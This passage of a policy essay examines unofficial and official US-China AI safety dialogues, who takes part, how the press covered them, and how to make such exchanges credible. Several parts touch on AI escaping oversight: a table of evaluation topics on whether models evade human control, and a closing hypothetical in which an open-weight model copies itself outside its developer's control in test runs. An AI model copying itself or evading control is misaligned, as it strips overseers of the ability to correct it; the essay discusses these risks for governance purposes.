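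They had also begun a glossary. In Munich that February, they discussed six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared the definitions their governments had published rather than trying to agree on shared ones. This was sensible, because a vague common definition would have hidden the disagreements the glossary was supposed to reveal.

Later in 2024, the two governments endorsed human control over nuclear weapons. The specialists had taken the same position earlier, but that does not show that the governments got the idea from them. The order of events did not show this for the 1972 missile treaty either.

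Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts twelve unofficial dialogues of this kind between China and the West. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, cites the figure in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment also convenes such meetings, according to his biography in Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. IDAIS and the Brookings dialogue may not be typical, because they publish more about themselves than private talks need to.

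### The official talks

For two years, there was little official dialogue alongside the unofficial exchanges. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Ryan Hass, who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, called the meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

The governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start a new dialogue, according to AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, published by Concordia AI.

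In late September the two leaders met again in Washington but reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). The day after the summit, however, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue in November, according to ABC News (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

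The two governments do not even use the same name for their AI dialogue. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, while the Chinese Foreign Ministry calls it the China-US AI Dialogue.

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the next summit, in Shenzhen, would take the dialogue further. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models.

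A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Brookings scheduled an online discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), for 23 November. Little is public about what the November round produced.

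### Who comes from China

The most obvious link to the Chinese state is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. She signed the IDAIS statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, and was the founding chair of CISS, which runs the dialogue with Brookings. The organisers list an employer beside almost every other signatory's name, but nothing beside hers.

About half of the 32 people who signed the Shanghai statement worked at Chinese institutions or, like Fu, had served the Chinese government. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks from AI* lists two signatories from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. It also lists a co-founder of the AI company StepFun, the head of the company RealAI, and two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped host the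 meeting.

Most of the others were academics. Tsinghua and Berkeley, where Russell works, are both state universities, but a Communist Party committee has the final say at Tsinghua, and Berkeley has no equivalent. Even Zhang, who does not work for the government, once ran Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, and could hardly have done so without dealing with officials.

These ties are mostly public, and Fu's career, unlike Pavlichenko's work for the KGB, is easy to look up. The blank beside her name is careless rather than sinister, but it could mislead a reader who had never heard of her.

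The same ties give the scientists access. After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, they met senior Chinese officials and company executives to present their statements. The organisers report that officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" for the red lines, a polite response that committed them to little.

Better evidence that such worries reach the leadership comes from outside IDAIS. AI Safety China's *Special Edition* on the July 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai mentions a speech by Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April. Zheng warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI systems.

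### The Americans and their funders

The Americans have also served in government. Hass worked on China policy in the Obama White House, and his Brookings colleague R. David Edelman spent years in a United Nations group of governmental experts on cybersecurity. Hass describes unofficial dialogues as talks between experts and former officials with no government affiliation, a description that also fits Fu Ying.

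In a response to skeptics of such talks, published by Brookings, Edelman said that serving officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues, and that outsiders can explore ideas while their governments keep "total deniability". That is a fair account of why governments find these talks useful. The same deniability also means that a participant's assurance that he speaks only for himself is little evidence that he does.

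Company ties are more prominent than they were in Pugwash. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. So did Dan Baer, presumably the former American ambassador, whom the organisers also list without an affiliation. Dan Hendrycks, who signed in Shanghai, runs the Center for AI Safety and advises two American companies, xAI and Scale AI. People from AI companies know how the systems work, but their employers could gain or lose a great deal of money from the rules the statements propose.

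The Safe AI Forum says that it takes no money from corporate AI labs. That excludes the most awkward donors, but the organisers' page does not name the actual donors. The Berggruen Institute plays an unusually large part in these exchanges. It helped to fund the Brookings dialogue and hosted IDAIS in Venice, where its president signed the statement. Its co-founder Gardels edits the magazine in which he compared the series to Pugwash. Nothing suggests that the institute told anyone what to think, but Pugwash found it harder to stop relying heavily on one generous backer than to start.

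### The complaint in Washington

In an article written shortly before the September summit, Kimmel summarised the case against talking to Beijing. He reported that one "vocal camp" thinks the Chinese side is "incentivized to give up very little in direct talks". On this view, long negotiations suit Beijing because they delay changes to the status quo. They may also help China look like a responsible power, or put off binding rules. Kimmel added that American officials can have the same reasons for wanting talks that achieve nothing.

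He did not name the critics, whose complaint is about negotiations between governments. They do not accuse Yao or Zhang of taking orders. Congress does not seem to have produced anything about the scientists' meetings like Dodd's report.

Critics also point to broken promises. In 2015 Xi agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets, but the agreement did not last, and it depended on judging the other side's intent. More recently, Americans have complained about Chinese companies that train models on the output of American ones. Kimmel called such objections "fair points" but denied that they make cooperation on safety hopeless. He would leave export controls to the trade talks and start with risks that threaten both countries, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

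A better answer to the charge of stalling is that delay harms the United States only if it holds back while it waits, and there is little sign of that. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The charge would become more serious if Washington began to trade its chip controls for progress in the dialogue. Participants in unofficial meetings have even less to trade, since they cannot commit either government.

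Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, defended the talks on other grounds, calling them "how we get visibility into where China is going" (quoted in Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Without them, she said, Americans would lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument may persuade a sceptical senator, but it would also give Chinese security officials a strong reason to stop their scientists from taking part.

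Kimmel also asked thirteen people, a mix of his professional contacts and people they recommended, to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China, and six worked on AI safety or unofficial dialogues. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other six were more hopeful about almost every topic.

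Thirteen people are too few to tell whether unofficial dialogues make participants naive about China, as a critic could conclude. People who expect talks to work are also more likely to join them, and the former officials had spent years on talks that failed for reasons unrelated to AI.

### The complaint in China

Kimmel mentions an article in Chinese state media that made a similar charge against the United States, accusing it of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. He thinks Beijing may see proposals for a pause in AI training as a covert way to contain China's rise.

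AI Safety China quotes Cai Cuihong, an AI governance scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, who states this worry more carefully. She favours exchanging methods for testing models and reporting incidents, but says China would not accept "compliance frameworks defined unilaterally by the US". She also warns against using AI security as a pretext for restricting open-source models and scientific exchange. Chinese scientists who remember the Cox Report have some reason to agree, because it ended contact between US and Chinese weapons laboratories.

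In July 2026 several large Chinese technology companies declined to meet the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and was making its first visit of this kind in seven years. Its vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, said that not getting the meetings "is itself a data point" (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*).

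The meaning of the refusal is less clear. Analysts told Razdan that it reflected Beijing's increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy. But the companies had their own reasons to decline. The commission reports to Congress on China's military and technology, and at the time of the visit Washington was accusing the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models. A company lawyer could have advised against the meeting without any instruction from the party. Chinese companies also do not avoid all such contact, since people from Zhipu, ByteDance and StepFun signed IDAIS statements in 2024 and 2025.

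### What the press did with the talks

The Chinese state press, at least in English, has been more restrained about the AI talks than Soviet newspapers were about Pugwash. When Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, by the Singapore journalists Lim and Kok (2026), reported a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. The official news agency's account, which China Daily carried as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), gave the AI talks one sentence at the end and did not mention the proposal.

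Four days later, as Xi arrived in the United States, the same newspaper, China Daily, published *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). The paper belongs to the party's propaganda department. Both experts came from CISS, Brookings's partner. Sun Chenghao wanted the two governments to name responsible departments and agree on which incidents required a warning. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, praised China's support for open-source technology and said it was good that the two countries were talking.

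This is the closest parallel to the Soviet practice, because specialists from an unofficial dialogue endorsed their leader's summit in a party newspaper while it was taking place. Yet Sun's suggestions were useful regardless of who printed them, he had made similar ones in May, and he also mentioned the rivalry over chips and export controls.

China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered a panel at Brookings on 6 October. The headline was cheerful, and the reporter added a paragraph on Xi's call for cooperation and an estimate that the best Chinese models were only about 3% behind their American rivals. But it also quoted James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China. Asked whether arms control was a suitable model for AI, he replied, "The short answer is no." It even quoted Kyle Chan of Brookings as saying that talks need a "green light from the top in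 China".

In July, Brookings described its dialogue with Tsinghua less warmly than China Daily did, writing that mutual interest, "not mutual trust", had sustained it. By November, Brookings was advertising a discussion of how the US and China were "moving forward", wording that would have suited China Daily. Brookings and China Daily differed in emphasis, but neither obviously misrepresented the talks. China Daily writes for foreigners, so Chinese-language coverage may be less balanced.

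The clearest publicity benefit went to Shanghai. On 24 July 2025, during the IDAIS meeting there, the city's party secretary received Geoffrey Hinton, who had won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and had come to warn about AI systems that deceive people. The party secretary used the occasion to call AI a strategic priority for Shanghai's development. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) included a photograph of the two men and presented Hinton as a guest of the city's World AI Conference.

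### What the statements reveal

Much of what the scientists signed carried little risk for them, since the Chinese government already agreed with it. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, also called for a global framework on AI "as soon as possible" in July 2025, the month of the Shanghai statement. The London statement of April 2026 was about keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists and criminals, and a month later Bessent described the planned official talks in almost the same terms. The London statement does not criticise any government.

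But the Chinese signatories also backed some less convenient ideas. In Venice they called for independent audits of AI developers and research on ways for states to check each other's safety claims, although Kimmel describes China as reluctant to offer that kind of transparency. In London they recommended delaying the release of models with dangerous cyber capabilities, and called such delays "particularly important" for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall once the public has downloaded them.

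China promotes open models, and Zhou Bo praised them in September. Yao and Zhang nevertheless signed the recommendation, and Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the passage in both languages. The recommendation is mild and mentions no Chinese company, so they gave up little by signing. Still, a delegation sent only to defend Chinese industry would have tried to keep it out.

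The English and Chinese versions of the London statement define "non-state actors" differently. In the English version, the term includes criminal groups and other non-governmental entities. A footnote in the Chinese version defines it as actors without government authorisation. The English definition covers a criminal gang that hacks hospitals on a government's behalf, but the Chinese one apparently does not.

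That could be a deliberate loophole, but a slip is more likely, because the English and Chinese texts differ elsewhere in a way that serves nobody's interests. Near the end, the stakes are trillions of dollars and millions of lives in the English text, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese one.

### What nobody outside can see

The participants' jobs, their published statements and some of their meetings with officials are on record. Whether the Chinese participants need approval for what they say, receive instructions or report afterwards can only be inferred. It is reasonable to infer that they do, given how closely officials supervised Zhou Peiyuan and the weapons specialists of 1988. But Zhou represented his country when hardly any Chinese scientists could travel, and the weapons specialists knew how to build hydrogen bombs, so their treatment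 is weak evidence of how officials treat a computer scientist who publishes with foreign colleagues.

No archive comparable to the Soviet one is open for these meetings either, so even small questions remain unanswered. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the 2025 meeting that his laboratory helped host. Two of his researchers are listed as signatories, but he is not. He may have disagreed with the text, been told not to sign it, or left early.

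## What would keep AI safety exchanges credible?

The organisers of an AI safety exchange cannot find out what participants' superiors told them beforehand. But they can control the guest list, the financial accounts and what the meeting publishes, and Pugwash had trouble with all three.

The most detailed advice comes from a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) drew on Pugwash, two handbooks by experienced organisers of Track II dialogues, and their own knowledge of AI governance. Their evidence is thin, because the handbooks mostly concern talks to end violent conflicts, and Guest and colleagues admit to limited experience with AI safety dialogues.

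### Choosing the participants

Organisers should invite people by name and refuse substitutes they have not agreed to. Otherwise a government can do what Moscow did in 1957, when it kept Petr Kapitsa at home and sent scientists of its own choosing. Under this rule a place will sometimes go unfilled, and the rule does not help if officials forbid every independent specialist to travel.

The handbooks recommend participants who are well connected to the groups the dialogue hopes to influence and willing to look beyond official positions. Few Soviet scientists were both, so an exchange probably needs some people who are well connected, like Aleksandr Shchukin, and some who are independent, like Kapitsa.

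Guest and colleagues also favour inviting people from other countries, so that the meeting looks less like a contest between two powers. But seven of the ten countries that produced the most AI research were clear American allies, so a wider guest list could leave the Chinese participants feeling outnumbered.

### Disclosing ties and funding

Participants should know one another's employers, past government posts and company interests before they meet. Telling the public who attended is harder, because attending can damage a career. Guest and colleagues suggest that organisers could name some participants and say that others also came. They don't think organisers could or should hide the names from governments, so withholding them would mainly keep them from journalists and voters.

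A sensible rule is to list the ties, including former posts, of anyone who signs a public statement, and to let people who only take part in the discussions stay unnamed. This protects the exchange from a later discovery like the one Pugwash risked when it hid Eric Burhop's part in the first conference. The rule will also lead some people to refuse to sign and give critics a list of targets.

Guest and colleagues recommend funding from foundations that have no party allegiance and no reputation for being hawkish or dovish, and they cite Cyrus Eaton as a cautionary example. Such donors can be hard to find, as the American Pugwash group learned after it gave up Eaton's money. If organizers publish their donors' names instead of turning donors away, they can keep the money and let outsiders judge for themselves.

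Organisers can tell all participants to assume that the others will report home. Asking participants to declare their instructions would be a mistake, because a supervised scientist cannot safely answer honestly.

### Publishing joint statements

The best argument for a joint statement is that each country may neglect safety because it expects the other to, and a text signed by experts from both is evidence that the worry is shared. Statements can also have practical effects. After the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of genetic engineering, the US National Institutes of Health adopted recommendations from its summary. Paul Berg, the main organiser, thought that inviting journalists had made those recommendations more legitimate. But Asilomar was about laboratory rules, and its participants did not have to reassure two rival governments.

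Pugwash's statements caused many of its quarrels with Washington, and a text that needs everyone's consent tends to omit anything one government finds unacceptable. Organisers can limit the damage by publishing only when the group has something specific to say, and by listing unresolved questions without saying who took which side. The resulting document is duller and may still annoy a ministry. Someone fluent in both languages should also compare the two versions before anyone signs. Such a check might have caught the discrepancies in the London statement of 2026.

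### Reporting to governments

Both sides will report to their governments, and the reports will sometimes be wrong. Aleksandr Topchiev told the Soviet Academy that his side had won the argument over the Vienna Declaration. Khrushchev may have mistaken Jerome Wiesner's opinion about inspections for an American offer.

Participants could guard against such errors by agreeing on one short summary for both capitals and marking every number and proposal in it as a personal opinion. Anyone could still send a private report, but officials could compare it with the summary. Participants would speak somewhat less candidly, and even an accurate summary can do harm, as the one from the Shanghai meeting on nuclear policy may have done.

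### Answering recited policy

Someone who answers every question with official policy may know nothing more, or may be unwilling to say more in front of his colleagues. If he is unwilling, a small working group helps. According to one of the handbooks, Indian and Pakistani submariners might be able to talk even when a larger group from the two countries is stuck, because they have done the same job.

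Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that Americans can't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously". But a detailed conversation often shows whether they have thought hard about it. So a good reply to a recited policy is a practical question, such as how the speaker's laboratory tests for the danger and what result would worry the speaker. Donald Brennan did much the same in 1962 when he raised his idea for a weapons lock with four Soviet participants, and he got one real answer.

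This test protects against empty talk, but it measures understanding, not honesty. The doctors who misled Matthew Meselson about Sverdlovsk would have passed easily, while an honest engineer who isn't allowed to discuss his work would fail. Organisers should also put the same questions to Americans, since an employee who repeats his company's safety policy is no more informative.

### Two kinds of leak

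In *Topics for track IIs*, a second report from the institute, Guest and Williams (2024) distinguish two things a government might fear. "Proliferation" means spreading know-how that helps a rival build more dangerous AI. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" means revealing, against a government's wishes, how advanced its country's systems are.

An engineer who explains how he trained a model to find software flaws spreads know-how. If he mentions only that his company has begun testing for that ability, he may still reveal a capability, because listeners will guess that the models are getting good at it. Listeners may also infer, rightly or wrongly, that participants who talk mainly about AI-enabled cyberattacks have seen their own systems get better at such attacks.

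Secrecy has dangers too. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the United States and China tell each other where their main AI data centres are and how capable their internal systems are, so that each can judge whether the other is close to something catastrophic. This is compatible with Guest and Williams, whose concern is disclosure that governments have not chosen.

It is unclear whether more openness would slow a race. Guest and Williams cite two mathematical models. The earlier one finds that better information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, while the later one finds this only where a small lead brings a large advantage. Scientists should not decide informally, on their governments' behalf, how open to be.

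*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) also warns that a partner could sabotage shared tools. It judges that rivals could cooperate more easily on research on verification and shared protocols than on joint infrastructure or evaluations. Siddiqui and one co-author work for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, so they have a stake in the answer.

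Neither paper sorts topics by whether the other side can check what it hears. The rough classification below adds that question to their judgements about leaks. A model's "weights" are the numbers that encode what it has learned, and an "open-weight" model is one whose developer has published them.

| Topic | Spreads know-how? | Reveals capabilities? | Can the other side check? |
|---|---|---|---|
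| Evaluation methods: can a model evade human control? | Some risk | Some risk | Yes, by running the test on an open-weight model |
| Evaluation methods: can a model help with weapons or cyberattacks? | High risk | High risk | Yes, but the test itself may teach dangerous skills |
| Incident reports: shared definitions and forms | Low risk | Low risk | Only later, by seeing whether each side uses them |
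| Incident reports: details of a failure in a private model | Some risk | High risk | Rarely, unless the failure also occurs in a public model |
| Safeguards: published ways to detect abnormal behaviour | Low risk | Low risk | Yes, on an open-weight model |
| Safeguards: how a company protects its weights from theft | High risk | Some risk | Hardly, without an inspection |
| Model internals: research on an open-weight model | Some risk | Low risk | Yes |
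| Model internals: design of an unreleased model | High risk | High risk | No, without access to it |

Evaluations are risky because testers often try to bring out a model's full ability, using clever instructions or extra training. Anyone who learns to do that for cyberattacks also learns something about making a better cyberweapon. Guest and Williams worry less about tests of whether a model can evade control, since a rival could hardly direct a system that escapes everyone's oversight.

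The hardest claims to check are about unreleased models and companies' security, which governments and companies most want to protect. Claims about public models and published methods are easier to check and mostly reveal less, so exchanges should start with those.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more optimistic, and compares such cooperation to Boeing and Airbus sharing information on aviation safety. The comparison understates the risk of sharing AI safety information, which is more likely than a report on an aircraft failure to help someone build a weapon.

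Another way to choose topics is to look for existing agreement. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 policy and company documents, 30 of them Chinese. The researchers found strong agreement on only two of the eight risks they tracked: unreliable systems, and users' lack of information about how a system works. For Track II, they suggest newer ideas, such as using AI to test other AI systems. Their American evidence relied heavily on an executive order by President Biden that is no longer in force, and they concede that agreement on a topic does not make it the most valuable one to discuss.

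### Working in parallel

Sheehan calls his own proposal "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its systems safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does, and the two would share warnings and testing methods that help both do this better. He treats binding agreements as a bonus.

Sharing safety methods needs less trust than a treaty, because neither side gives up anything in return for a promise. If a Chinese laboratory falsely claims to have adopted a safeguard, an American laboratory that adopted the same safeguard is still better off. The remaining danger is that shared methods will strengthen a rival. Sheehan would accept that risk for a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, so people will disagree about which techniques are worth sharing.

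He also thinks the United States should walk away if Chinese officials offer safety work only in return for looser chip controls, because half-hearted work will not make anything safe. The governments have not kept safety and trade fully separate. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the two sides held the September dialogue as part of their trade consultations. But *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American proposal did not include chip controls.

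Parallel work offers no protection if one country decides that speed matters more than safety. Sheehan concedes that it may prove insufficient.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A lock that prevents an unauthorised nuclear launch does not make the bomb more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared basic designs for such locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, when the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

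Safety and capability are harder to separate in AI. Training a model on human feedback makes it both easier to control and more useful. Research into what happens inside models seems to have helped developers build ones that handle longer texts. This overlap makes exchanges harder to trust, because someone who declines to answer may be hiding a danger or just protecting a product, and a sincere question about safety can look like espionage. But a rival's claim to have adopted a safety method is easier to believe when the method also improves its product.

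Companies also hold much of the knowledge about AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons. An official may describe safeguards he does not understand, and an engineer has commercial secrets to keep as well as national ones. Yet AI researchers publish far more than bomb designers did. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than those from any other two countries. Outsiders can therefore compare what a specialist says in a meeting with what he and his colleagues have published, which was rarely possible with a Soviet weapons physicist.

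Open-weight models make credibility easier still to establish. If a Chinese company says that its published model refuses to help with cyberattacks, an American can download the model and test the claim. An American company's claims are harder to check if it keeps its weights private, so the Chinese participants may have better evidence on this point. But the test reveals little about how the company trained the model, and nothing about what it has not released. A model that passes may also fail after someone retrains it.

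The most serious difference is that no instrument detects AI training runs the way seismometers detect nuclear tests. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty told missile types apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No comparable physical measurement would reveal a harmful AI system in advance. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI assurance, argues that observing a model's behaviour cannot verify the safety claims that regulators now want to rely on.

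Researchers are working on substitutes, such as ways to confirm how much computing power a company used. These methods are at an early stage and would have to withstand tampering. An inspector in a data centre might also learn how its security works. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified cameras of limited resolution. A similar device for AI would have to record only the information needed to answer an agreed question.

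Designing a verification system together would make both sides more likely to trust it, but would also give each a chance to build in a hidden way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the design and paying outsiders to find flaws. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on verification could also help people evade it. Until such a system works, a participant's assurance about a secret training run deserves about as much weight as General Talensky's remark about mobile missiles.

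### Why not leave it to governments?

A critic could accept that the scientists are honest and still want the exchanges to stop. Only governments can commit their countries, and a private researcher may not know which facts would help a rival. A Chinese group that reports home and coordinates its questions has an advantage over Americans who speak only for themselves, because it can piece together hints that seemed harmless on their own. Amateurs can also confuse an official negotiation, as Wiesner may have done.

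These objections became stronger when the governments agreed to hold their own dialogue, which Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced in September. The dialogue's planned agenda includes pre-release testing of powerful systems, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. Even Siddiqui and colleagues, who favour Track II, would have governments handle the capabilities that bear on national security.

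They are right about that. Governments should also be the only ones to make promises, exchange negotiating figures and give warnings about live incidents. But scientists can still do a good deal. Official talks depend on the state of relations, and two years passed between the Geneva meeting and the agreement to try again. An official who suggests an idea may seem to be making an offer, whereas a professor can withdraw the idea the next morning. Diplomats cause confusion too, as Arthur Dean may have done in 1962.

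The worry about a well-coordinated delegation is the hardest to answer. Training participants to keep secrets would help a little, but choosing subjects that involve few secrets would help more, because a delegation wouldn't gain much from hints about a model that anyone can download.

### A statement on AI that copies itself

An exchange might want to publish a joint statement on AI systems that copy themselves to computers outside their developer's control. IDAIS called this a red line in 2024, and Guest and Williams class it as an evasive ability, a category that is safer to discuss than weapons. But they warn that tests for it could help people build more independent AI agents.

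The organisers invite six researchers who have run such tests, two well-connected former officials, and a chair from Singapore. All participants are shown one another's ties and the name of the foundation paying for the meeting. The first draft says that developers must prevent uncontrolled copying, which anybody could sign. A Chinese participant adds that his government attaches great importance to safety, and an American says that her company's policy already covers the problem. The chair asks both what test result would make their employers delay a release. Neither can name one, so the statement is not ready.

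A working group then writes a test, and a team from each country runs it on the same open-weight model. The model copies itself in 10 of 100 attempts for one team and 35 for the other, which had given it better tools. The group can now write a useful statement that specifies the tools, the number of attempts and the result that counts as crossing the line. The statement also lists a question the group could not settle, which is whether companies should have to report results from unreleased models. Both governments receive the same two-page summary, which notes that no participant spoke for either government.

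The signatures would still be weak evidence of anyone's intentions, but outsiders would have a test they could run on any open-weight model from either country. A company would give stronger evidence of its intentions if it later published a failing result and delayed its product, because that would cost it money.

The same procedure would be a bad idea for biological or chemical weapons, because the test would contain dangerous knowledge and the two sides might define such knowledge differently. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a Chinese benchmark that grouped hazardous chemicals with illegal content such as gambling and pornography, whereas Biden's order focused on how much AI would add to a weapon-maker's abilities. Scientists could usefully compare those two definitions in public and leave the tests to a government channel.
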